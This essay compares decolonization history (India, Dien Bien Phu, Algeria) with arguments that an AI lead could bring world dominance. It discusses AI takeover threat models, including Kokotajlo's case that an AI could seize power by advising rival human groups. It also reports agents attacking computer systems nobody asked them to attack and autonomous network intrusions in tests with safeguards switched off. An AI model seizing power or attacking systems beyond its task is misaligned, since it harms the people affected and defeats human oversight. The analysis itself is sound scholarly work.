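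The Second World War did more than the First to end colonial rule. Between December 1941 and April 1942, Japan captured almost every European colony in Southeast Asia, including the British base at Singapore. Macmillan's *Decolonization and the Global Cold War* argues that the empires had depended on an enormous difference in power between rulers and ruled, which had greatly narrowed by 1945. The Dutch and French had to reconquer their Asian colonies from nationalists who had declared independence as Japan surrendered.

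Thomas, in *Europe, the War, and the Colonial World*, warns against uncritically accepting the Second World War as the turning point. Britain, France and the Netherlands were exhausted by the war but tried to keep most of their empires. They wanted colonial raw materials for rebuilding at home, and thought that empires would help them keep up with the United States and the Soviet Union. Eleven years after the war, France could still send hundreds of thousands of men to Algeria. Portugal stayed neutral in the war and still lost its African empire in 1975. Exhaustion helps explain why Britain left India in 1947, but it explains the later departures from Africa much less well.

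### India in 1947

The British left India in 1947, although no army had driven them out. In August 1942 the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, called on them to leave at once, and crowds cut railway and telegraph lines across northern India. The British used more than fifty battalions against the movement, arrested tens of thousands of people and restored order within weeks.

By 1946 the British had lost much of the Indian cooperation and money on which their rule depended. India had once helped pay for Britain's wars elsewhere, but in 1939–40 Britain agreed to pay most of the cost of using Indian troops abroad, and by 1945 it owed India more than £1 billion. The Indian army had grown to over two million men, and the British could not be sure it would obey orders to put down another rising. In February 1946 about 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. The viceroy,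 Lord Wavell, warned London that year that the British could not govern the whole country beyond about the spring of 1948.

These events fit Robinson's theory that colonial governments had to leave or rule by force once they ran out of local partners. Britain could have sent more troops, but its voters wanted their soldiers home and its new Labour government did not want to fight. Britain brought its departure forward to August 1947 and divided British India into India and Pakistan. Klose gives estimates of between 200,000 and a million deaths in the violence that followed, and more than ten million people fled their homes.

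Macmillan's textbook calls the demand for self-determination and racial equality the most basic cause of the empires' collapse. India fits this explanation, since no government could arrest everyone who had stopped cooperating. But independence did not always follow a strong nationalist movement. In the Belgian Congo, organized nationalism was only a few years old when Belgium left in 1960. In Madagascar, the French brutally crushed a major uprising in 1947–49, and the island still became independent in 1960. Demands from the colonies made rule more expensive everywhere, but they do not fully explain why governments gave up colonies where they had defeated uprisings.

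### Dien Bien Phu

France lost Indochina partly on the battlefield. The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement under Ho Chi Minh, began the war in 1946 with captured and homemade weapons. When the Communists won the Chinese civil war at the end of 1949, the Viet Minh gained a friendly government across the border. In the autumn of 1950 they destroyed a French force of about 6,000 men along the border road, killing or capturing most of them, and opened the way for regular supplies from China.

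In November 1953 French paratroopers occupied Dien Bien Phu, a valley in northwestern Vietnam near the Laotian border. The French commander, Henri Navarre, hoped to block the road to Laos and draw the Viet Minh into attacking a strong position. Aircraft would bring in everything the garrison needed. His artillery officers believed that the Viet Minh could not get many heavy guns through the mountains, and that French guns would quickly silence any that arrived.

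China had given the Viet Minh American 105-millimeter howitzers captured from the Chinese Nationalists and in the Korean War. Thousands of soldiers and porters used ropes and pulleys to haul the guns, which weighed about two tons each, along jungle tracks. Each gun took an average of about seven nights to move, and was then dug into the hillsides above the valley. French gunners and pilots had trouble finding the guns and could seldom destroy them.

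The attack on Dien Bien Phu began on 13 March 1954, with almost 50,000 Viet Minh troops against about 11,000 on the French side. Within two weeks shelling had closed the airstrip, and the garrison then depended on parachutes for supplies and reinforcements. Viet Minh soldiers dug trenches ever closer to the French positions and took them one at a time. The garrison fell on 7 May, and the Viet Minh captured more than 11,000 men. By Western estimates, about 8,000 Viet Minh soldiers had died, at least twice as many as the French side lost in the fighting.

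Cheap rifles and submachine guns had kept the Viet Minh in the field for years, but to take a fortified camp they needed heavy artillery, which they could not make. Unlike Samori, who had lost his main foreign supply of rifles, the Viet Minh had a land border with a large state that gave them guns and shells for its own reasons. Outside supply mattered more in this battle than the low price of infantry weapons.

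The French had lost less than a twentieth of their forces in Indochina and could have gone on fighting. But the United States was already paying most of the cost of the war, and the French public was tired of it. In July, France agreed at a conference in Geneva to withdraw from northern Vietnam, and its last troops left the south in 1956.

### Algeria

France won most of the fighting in Algeria but still had to leave. When the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt on 1 November 1954, France had about 50,000 soldiers in the country, according to Médard's *The military aspects of the Algerian War*. By August 1956 it had 460,000.

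The French first cut off the FLN's supplies. In 1957 they completed the Morice Line, an electrified and mined fence along the Tunisian border. People could get through it, but a break in the wire showed the army where to send its troops. According to Chemins de mémoire's *1958 A new Republic at war*, the number of weapons crossing that border fell from about 1,000 a month in May 1957 to 100 in early 1958. When FLN units tried to force their way across that spring, they lost about 4,000 men.

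In February 1959 General Maurice Challe, an air force officer, went on the offensive. He moved his best troops across the country from west to east, concentrating them on one FLN stronghold after another. Small hunting units stayed behind in the hills to track the survivors. By March 1960, by Médard's figures, the French had killed 33,800 fighters and captured 14,100, and about 22,000 remained. The FLN had started with perhaps 46,000 fighters, so it must have recruited some 24,000 more during the campaign, unless many of the dead were civilians. A journal article, *Le plan Challe*, concludes that the guerrillas inside Algeria survived only because France interrupted the plan and took its paratroopers home.

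France also still had many Algerian soldiers. About 210,000 Muslims served on its side, nearly ten for each guerrilla still inside the country. But the army had moved some 2.3 million people into camps, roughly a quarter of the Muslim population, and its use of torture had caused a scandal in France. In December 1960, only months after the army's greatest successes, large crowds in Algerian cities demonstrated for independence.

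Another 30,000 or so FLN soldiers waited in Tunisia and Morocco, where the French army could not follow them without causing an international crisis. When French aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef in February 1958, killing about 70 people, Tunisia took the case to the United Nations, and France had to accept British and American mediation. According to the Library of Congress country study, political events had overtaken the French army's successes by the time Challe achieved them.

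The Algerian War cost France 54 billion new francs, or about 7 billion a year, which was between 2 and 3 percent of the country's annual output. The whole reconquest of Sudan in 1896–98 had cost Britain little more than a tenth of 1 percent of a single year's output. The Boer War had been a heavier burden than Algeria, but few other colonial wars of its time were nearly as heavy a burden.

Winning the war would not have ended the expense of keeping Algeria. France would have had to either hold down some nine million Muslims indefinitely or make them full citizens, with a large share of the seats in its parliament. President Charles de Gaulle wanted neither. In January 1961 about three-quarters of voters supported letting Algerians decide their own future. Challe helped lead a coup attempt against de Gaulle that April, but it collapsed within days. France and the Algerian nationalists agreed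 on a ceasefire in March 1962, and Algeria became independent in July.

### Pressure from outside and new norms

The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed European colonial rule, though for different reasons and not consistently. The Soviet Union supported anticolonial movements with weapons and training. In 1949 the United States threatened to stop the Netherlands' Marshall Plan aid for postwar rebuilding, and the Dutch gave up Indonesia that December. In 1956 Britain and France sent troops to retake the Suez Canal after Egypt nationalized it. The operation went well militarily, but the United States refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. Yet the United States helped pay for the French war in Indochina because it cared more about stopping communism there than about ending colonial rule.

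Colonial rule was also losing its legitimacy. The United Nations began with only 51 members in 1945, but each new state that joined gained a vote, and 17 African colonies became independent in 1960 alone. That December, the General Assembly declared in Resolution 1514 that all peoples have a right to self-determination. No state voted against it, but nine abstained, including Britain, France and the United States. Jansen and Osterhammel consider this loss of legitimacy historically unique, because when earlier empires fell, people had expected other empires to replace them.

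The resolution came too late to explain most of the departures of 1960, though the change in opinion behind it had begun earlier. Portugal shows that a determined government could resist that opinion for years. It was a dictatorship, so it had less to fear from its voters, and it fought rebels in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau for more than a decade despite repeated condemnation at the United Nations. Portuguese officers, tired of these wars, overthrew the dictatorship in April 1974, and the new government left Africa the following year.

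### The falling value of territory

A different explanation is that colonies stopped being worth what they cost. The political scientist Erik Gartzke and the economist Dominic Rohner developed this idea in 2011 to explain both why empires grew and why strong states later stopped wanting them. In simplified form, ruling a territory pays if:

R − w × n > T

Here R is what the ruler can take from the territory, n is the number of soldiers and officials needed to hold it, w is the cost of each, and T is what the ruler could gain from it by trade alone. A new military technology lowers n, and empires expand. As the weapons spread to the colonized people, n rises again. Economic growth at home raises w, because soldiers have to be drawn from better-paid work. In a modern economy, land and minerals also matter less than skills and complex production, which an army cannot easily seize, so R falls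 relative to T.

The main evidence for this theory is the broad pattern it sets out to explain, which is that states now rarely try to keep their neighbors' land even when they could conquer it. Gartzke and Rohner also cite research showing that British capital went to middle-income countries and not to colonies. This suggests that investors did not need colonial rule, but it may also mean that many colonies had never been worth much, in which case their value could not have fallen as much. Gartzke and Rohner accept that moral arguments may have helped to end empire, but point out that Europeans had ignored such arguments for centuries.

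Bonfatti (2012), in *Trade and the Pattern of European Imperialism, 1492-2000*, works out the trade side in more detail. In his model two industrial countries sell manufactures to a possible colony in exchange for raw materials. Suppose that all three have one unit of raw materials, both industrial countries have two units of manufactures, and the colony has none. The price of manufactures, measured in raw materials, equals total raw materials divided by total manufactures among the countries that trade. With free trade it is:

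3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

If one industrial country takes the colony and shuts its rival out, the price becomes:

2 ÷ 2 = 1

The conqueror now sells its goods for a third more, so equal rivals have a reason to race for colonies, as they did after 1880. If the rival has only one unit of manufactures, the price is 1 with or without the conquest, so a clear industrial leader, such as Britain in the mid-nineteenth century, gains nothing by shutting that rival out. After 1945, industrial countries increasingly sold different kinds of manufactures to each other, and colonial markets mattered less.

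The model fits the rush for colonies after 1880 better than the decades before it, when Britain was the clear leader but still annexed the Punjab and part of Burma. Bonfatti names Algeria and the Portuguese colonies as exceptions to the economic account of the end of empire. Algeria's value was rising when France left, because French engineers had found large oil and gas fields in the Sahara in 1956. But France did not need to govern Algeria to get the oil, because the ceasefire agreements protected the French companies' rights, although Algeria took majority control of the companies in 1971.

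Trade could replace conquest only if other countries kept their markets open. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) reports the criticism that trade policy may matter more for peace than the amount of trade. In the 1930s high tariffs made colonies look valuable, and Japan went to war partly to secure a supply of raw materials. After 1945 the United States promoted lower tariffs and protected the sea routes, so France or the Netherlands could give up a colony and still buy its products. The Dutch economy grew quickly after the Netherlands lost Indonesia.

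The falling value of territory best explains why Britain and France gave up so much of Africa around 1960 with little fighting. It explains Indian independence less well, because Britain left before trade among industrial countries grew greatly. In India, as in Algeria, the rising cost of control mattered more.

### What did not reverse

Decolonization did not return all the land Europeans had conquered. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, independence transferred power to the settlers' descendants, who often took more land once they governed themselves. The US government now holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and individual Native Americans, roughly 2.5 percent of the country. Māori land makes up about 5 percent of New Zealand. Indigenous Australians have recovered more. Since the 1970s they have gained legal rights over about half the continent, but much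 of this land is remote and many of the rights are shared.

The settlers' share of the population explains much of the difference. Europeans became large majorities in these four countries through immigration and because disease had killed much of the earlier population. In Algeria they were only about a tenth of the population, and most of the million settlers fled in 1962. White minorities lost power in Rhodesia in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994. Conquest lasted where settlers had replaced most of the earlier population, even though Britain and France gave up rule over much larger populations elsewhere.

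The income gap also outlasted colonial rule. Average income in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to the economics blog ChatGDP. The 1800 figure is little more than a guess, because nobody recorded incomes in Mali then. By Maddison's estimates, Mali's average income was roughly a sixteenth of Britain's in 1960, when Mali became independent from France, so the gap grew both before and after independence.

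The gap in wealth between two countries can widen without any further conquest. ChatGDP compares countries to cyclists going downhill: a fixed delay between two riders becomes a longer distance as both speed up. If one country follows another's path a hundred years behind, and the leader grows by 0.3 percent a year, the leader is about 1.35 times as rich. At 2 percent a year, the same delay makes it more than seven times as rich.

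Most former colonies have gained independence but have not closed the income gap. PoliSciData's *Decolonization Didn't Boost Growth, But Democracy Risen Sharply After Independence* summarizes a study that found no general rise in growth after independence. Jansen and Osterhammel find no direct link between a country's colonial past and its present wealth. Nepal was never a colony and is still poor, while South Korea, which Japan ruled harshly until 1945, now has an average income close to Britain's.

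## The argument that a lead in AI would bring dominance, 2014–2026

Since 2014, several writers on AI have argued that whoever leads in advanced AI might come to produce more than the rest of the world combined, or might gain control of the world by a quicker route. Governments and AI companies now use versions of this argument, sometimes with the industrial revolution as their example. Nineteenth-century Britain could defeat almost any opponent outside Europe, but at its peak, around 1870, it produced only about 9 percent of the world's output by Maddison's estimates.

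### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard name, "decisive strategic advantage," in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By his definition, a country or project has this advantage if its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination."

Bostrom compared how long AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with how far the nearest rival trails the leader. If the rise takes decades, a rival one year behind will have similar abilities to the leader throughout, but if it takes weeks, the leader could finish before the rival has started.

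A leader might not use such an advantage. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought internal disagreement and fear of failure might hold back a human government but would be less likely to restrain a superintelligent machine with its own goals.

### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

Bostrom's argument did not depend on colonial history, but Kokotajlo (2020) used that history in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that even a modest lead might be enough for dominance. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group, and made clear that he was not a historian. He wanted to know whether an AI system could seize power for itself, but the same reasoning applies to people who control a better AI than anyone else.

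Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from opponents who had more cannon than he did. None of the three had industrial weapons, and they spent much of their time fighting rivals from their own side. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, little initial knowledge of it, and only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents.

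By Kokotajlo's own figures, however, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, at least 80 for every Spaniard. Kokotajlo sees winning these allies as a large part of the conquerors' skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have taken Mexico, and he thinks the Spaniards' real advantage was experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. An AI might likewise gain power by advising one group of people in its conflicts with others, without any war between humans and robots.

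Readers objected that smallpox accounted for much of Spain's success. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of "chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories of the conquests. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso took only ports, and Kokotajlo overstates Afonso's success when he says the plan was complete by 1513. Afonso failed to take Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515, and Portugal never fully stopped Asian merchants from shipping spices up the Red Sea. The two conquests that gave Spain control over millions of people both took place during epidemics.

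The conquerors also failed more often than Kokotajlo allows. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. The Portuguese lost to Chinese fleets in 1521 and 1522. A small, experienced force with a modest lead can sometimes bring down a divided empire, but we can't estimate how often from three successes.

### The industrial explosion

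Later versions of the argument rely less on cunning and more on speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year. AI has been improving much faster. By their estimates, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms have made training three times as efficient each year, and improvements added after training contribute another factor of three:

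4.5 × 3 × 3 ≈ 40

They round this down to "more than 30x". If growth continues at roughly that rate, AI research effort would exceed the human total soon after matching it.

New designs bring coercive power only once someone builds them. In the Second World War, Allied factories at their height built over 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as the Axis powers did (Foreign Affairs, 2023). The last step in the argument is therefore an "industrial explosion". At present, more machines need more workers, and the number of workers grows slowly. If AI could run robots well enough to do physical work, factories could build robots that build more factories, and the labor force would grow as fast as output. Energy, minerals and the time it takes to build a factory would still limit growth.

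Faster progress would also make a short lead worth more. European infantry went from flintlock muskets to magazine rifles in about fifty years. At ten times that speed, the change would take five years, and an army two years behind would be as outdated as one twenty years behind at the original pace. A twenty-year lag in rifles mattered little for Ethiopia in 1896, but a similar lag in aircraft would have mattered a great deal by 1935.

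Faster technological progress would not make people think or decide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925–2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

### Davidson's model of growth

A country with an industrial explosion might become dominant without fighting anyone. Tom Davidson, a colleague of MacAskill and Moorhouse at Forethought, examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He deliberately leaves out military action, including attempts by other countries to stop the leader.

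In recent history, growth has been roughly exponential. If two countries both grow by 2 percent a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson thinks that AI able to do both mental and physical work would change this, because a country could turn output directly into more labor by building chips and robots. More labor would then produce more output, and growth would get faster and faster. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth by much. His equation for a country's output is:

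Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose that k is 0.01, time is in years, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate |
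|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 3.3% |
| 40 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 10% |
| 49 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 51.0 | 100% |

The leader starts out twice as large and is six times as large after 40 years. In year 49 it produces 98 percent of the two countries' combined output. In year 50 its output becomes infinite under the equation. That is impossible, so the equation can describe only a period of acceleration that ends when some resource runs short.

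The follower stays fifty years behind the leader on the same path, reaching the leader's initial output of 2 in year 50. If the leader eventually stopped growing, the follower would catch up.

Davidson suggests that a leader could avoid this by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could make a temporary lead permanent. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the resources in space.

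### Trade and the figure of 70 percent

The model treats each country as a separate economy, but countries trade. If two followers, each with an output of 1, traded freely with each other, they would act as a single economy of 2 and keep up with the leader. To outgrow everyone else, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter.

Davidson thinks advanced AI could plausibly lift the American share above half. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, he writes, and a similar increase would put the United States at about 70 percent. Multiplying the American share itself by eight would give 200 percent, so the calculation has to be about output relative to the rest of the world. If the United States produces 25 and everyone else 75, an eightfold relative rise gives:

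200 ÷ (200 + 75) ≈ 73%

This roughly matches his figure, but the eightfold rise is questionable. Maddison estimates Britain's share at 1.1 percent in 1500, 2.9 percent in 1700 and 9.1 percent in 1870. The share rose eightfold only if measured from 1500, long before the industrial revolution. It roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870.

The starting point matters too. The United States has about 25 percent of world output at market exchange rates, but only about 15 percent after adjusting for price differences between countries, as Maddison's figures do.

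| Rise relative to the rest of the world | Starting from 25% | Starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Eightfold | 73% | 59% |
| Threefold | 50% | 35% |

Seventy percent is therefore near the top of the range. Britain's share of world manufacturing rose about tenfold between 1750 and 1860, so a very large increase is possible in the sectors that a new technology changes most. But Britain started from a tiny share, and a country that already has a quarter of the world economy may find it harder to multiply its share.

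A group of countries could start from a stronger position. Davidson points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if building superintelligence took a huge amount of industry.

### Supply chains and copying

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would need years to replace them by present methods. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be costly, but argues that the leader could withstand it. If output fell by two-thirds everywhere, a country with more than half of world output would keep its share, and it would soon recover if its economy then doubled every year. It could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms of trade.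 But output might not fall equally everywhere, and a leader that lost access to essential machines could suffer more than its rivals.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, while other countries can buy it, take it apart or hire people who understand it. Japan and later China grew quickly in this way during the twentieth century. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Just by announcing o1, a model that did better the longer it worked on a problem, OpenAI made similar systems easier for others to build.

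Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to sell abroad. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson describes American AI systems telling German workers how to convert German factories to make robots. American firms would compete for such contracts, and the robots would be in Germany. He therefore concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying, which would mean stopping its own companies from making profitable sales. A group that had seized power might do this, or a bloc of allies might do it against an authoritarian rival.

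Britain similarly banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill and memorized the designs, left for America in 1789 and soon had spinning machines running in Rhode Island.

Davidson also considers whether outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners cut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of this might keep the first group from forming. He thinks a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together, and that the risk is smaller for a single country because its government can stop part of it from breaking away.

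Kokotajlo replied that Davidson overestimated how much copying would help followers. People take months to get a new product, work out how it was made and set up a factory to make it. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, six months would bring fifty years of ordinary progress, and whatever the followers copied would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder once AI systems had replaced the staff a foreign government could recruit.

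Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, so they would also copy faster. Kokotajlo assumed their AI would be much worse than the leader's. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the leader sells its best systems abroad and how quickly it can build factories. Davidson agreed that a country could outgrow the rest if it gained most of the world's useful machinery within about six months, but he was less confident that robots and factories could multiply that fast.

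### Official and industry versions

The White House paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) asked whether AI would cause a second divergence like the one that followed the industrial revolution. It called the future effects uncertain, but described the administration's goal as "American AI dominance", partly through technology exports. The government's July 2025 action plan had assumed more confidently that the country that came to dominate AI would gain overwhelming economic and military advantages, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*. Senator Ted Cruz extended the idea to culture, telling a conference that "the values of that nation will dominate AI," according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

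Exports fit poorly with Davidson's conclusion that the leader must prevent copying. The American government has tried to restrict sales of the most advanced chips while promoting other American technology abroad. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, defended that combination at the same conference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put more weight on restriction. It argued in 2026 that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they stopped China from evading chip controls and from training its models on the outputs of American ones.

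Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He wanted companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up, but only as much as the American lead over China allowed. If China got ahead, he warned, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

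In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei skips most of the steps between a better model and a stronger army. A country still has to find the minerals, build the drones, train the units and get them to the fighting. One country could have the best model while another had more AI at work in its factories. These are the first two of the five links, and Amodei mostly takes them for granted, although Davidson, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, at least tries to explain how AI would increase production.

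A lead in computing power may matter more than a lead of a few months in research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. More computing power lets a country run more AI systems as researchers and as workers in its economy and armed forces. He concludes that the United States can probably slow its AI development without undue risk.

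The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more cautious about what a lead would bring. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance." A government would have to apply it to growth, weapons or influence over information, and do so more cheaply than by other means. The government might also lose control of the AI or face political upheaval at home. CNAS still advises the United States to study when it might intervene to stop China from developing such AI. It also advises preparing to copy or steal the AI if China gets there first, which makes sense only if a leader cannot reliably keep its technology to itself.

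In an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt (a historian, an internet researcher and a former head of Google) make the most direct comparison with empire. They call AI an imperial technology because it depends on scarce chips, energy, minerals and capital that a few Chinese and American companies control. Other countries come to depend on models that they cannot inspect and that a foreign supplier can switch off. The essay attributes Britain's nineteenth-century power mainly to its control of coaling stations, shipping routes, telegraph cables and finance, and only secondarily to its territory or factories. On this view the leader gains power by selling AI to everyone, whereas in Davidson's model the leader has to withhold it.

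Ferguson and colleagues also doubt that such a position would last. HMS *Dreadnought*, a new type of battleship that Britain launched in 1906, made the rest of Britain's own fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. British naval spending roughly doubled between 1900 and 1914. They think the contest between China and the United States may also depend on who can pay for it. In 2024 the American government spent more on interest (about $881 billion) than on defense (about $874 billion). The economist Andrew Watt replies that debt in a country's own currency is not a crushing burden, and that real resources matter more. Electricity may be the better example of a limit, since Ferguson and colleagues describe the American grid as a weakness and cheap power as a Chinese strength.

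### State, company or small group

Most official statements assume that a country would control the leading AI, but private companies are building it. *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations) reports that the American government put about $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

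Davidson thinks a single company could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world, though a country is more likely to. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more machines and factories than everyone else had. He values the world's stock at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. He originally expected a doubling to take about a year, in which case the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, but he later added that faster growth now seemed more plausible to him. A company might find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its rivals, though its own government would have strong reasons to intervene.

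A small group inside a country or company could also take control. Governments have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. Davidson fears that obedient AI systems could replace enough of them to make a coup easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this danger as separate from a takeover by AI itself. The American government and American companies might also be unable to control the AI systems they had built. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

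It may matter little to people outside the United States whether an American company or the American government owns the most advanced AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who fears a future in which a few companies hold most resources and everyone else has only feeble AI. Liu especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems, and thinks they should be open and cheap.

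The East India Company is the best-known case of a firm that conquered a large country. The British government took over the company's Indian territories in 1858, a century after the Battle of Plassey.

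## Limits on turning an AI lead into coercive power

A country that led in advanced AI would still have to turn that lead into factories, weapons, victories and control of territory, and it could fail at any of these steps, as the colonial powers sometimes did. Governments have begun to use AI in war and to test what it can do to computer networks, so there is some evidence on the early steps, but much less on whether AI could help a government rule people against their will.

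### How quickly armies absorb a new technology

Steam and electricity are general-purpose technologies: people use them across the economy and keep improving them. Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that AI is another. Unlike a single new weapon, they argue, such technologies improve many military tasks at once, most of them undramatic, and raise the output of the factories that supply the army. The largest effects take decades to appear because people first have to invent complementary devices, learn new skills and reorganize their work.

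In the test case of electricity, some military uses came quickly and others took decades. Manufacturers had practical generators by the 1870s, and armies and navies soon used searchlights to guard forts and harbors at night. The British navy began to fit wireless telegraphs only in 1900, and by 1914 about half of its battle fleet had electrical systems that let one officer fire all of a ship's big guns together. The German air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. Radar relies on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz demonstrated in 1888, but it had its main effect in the Second World War.

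Factories were just as slow to benefit from electric motors. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large motor gained little, because belts and shafts still carried the power to every machine. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, and the full effect on productivity came in the 1920s.

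Few people foresaw how armies would use electricity. Many writers expected death rays, and even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and one of the best-informed enthusiasts, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever." That same year, Russian operators jammed Japanese naval signals.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that a general-purpose technology favors armies backed by a strong civilian industry. The Russian army trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, but Russia had no leading electrical firm and imported essential parts. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans listened to poorly protected Russian radio messages and captured about 100,000 men.

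Ding and Dafoe compare submarines, which required a narrower set of skills, to check whether Russia was simply backward at everything. Russia's best submarines matched foreign ones, but Britain had several times as many, and Russia relied on Germany for engines. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the account of Tannenberg.

If AI follows electricity's timetable, it would have its full military effect around the 2050s, about forty years after the advances that began the present wave. Ding and Dafoe wrote this before AI was doing much research, and they allowed that delays might be getting shorter. AI can now speed up invention, and an army can copy a capable AI agent instead of spending years training a specialist. But AI does much less to speed up building factories, testing weapons or persuading officers to reorganize.

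Suppose that half of a forty-year delay consists of work that AI makes ten times faster. The delay then becomes:

20 ÷ 10 + 20 = 22 years

If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work, it becomes:

36 ÷ 10 + 4 = 7.6 years

Nobody knows the right share, and the slow part can be hard to speed up. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

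Armies have at least been quick to start using AI. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *Losing the War of the Future*, CNAS analyst Paul Scharre (2026) reports that American forces used AI to rank targets and plan strikes in the war with Iran in early 2026. More than a million people in the US Defense Department have used AI models. By Ding and Dafoe's standard, this is only a beginning, just as buying one generator did not electrify an army. AI that does research will probably shorten the delay considerably but not remove it, and the effects should come soonest where the work is entirely digital.

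### Cyberattacks and codebreaking

Cyberattack is the clearest case of an AI lead becoming a weapon without new factories. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a British government test on a simulated company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to break through an earlier, weakly defended network. The new network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

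Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. In a real war, an attacker would face defenders who also had AI.

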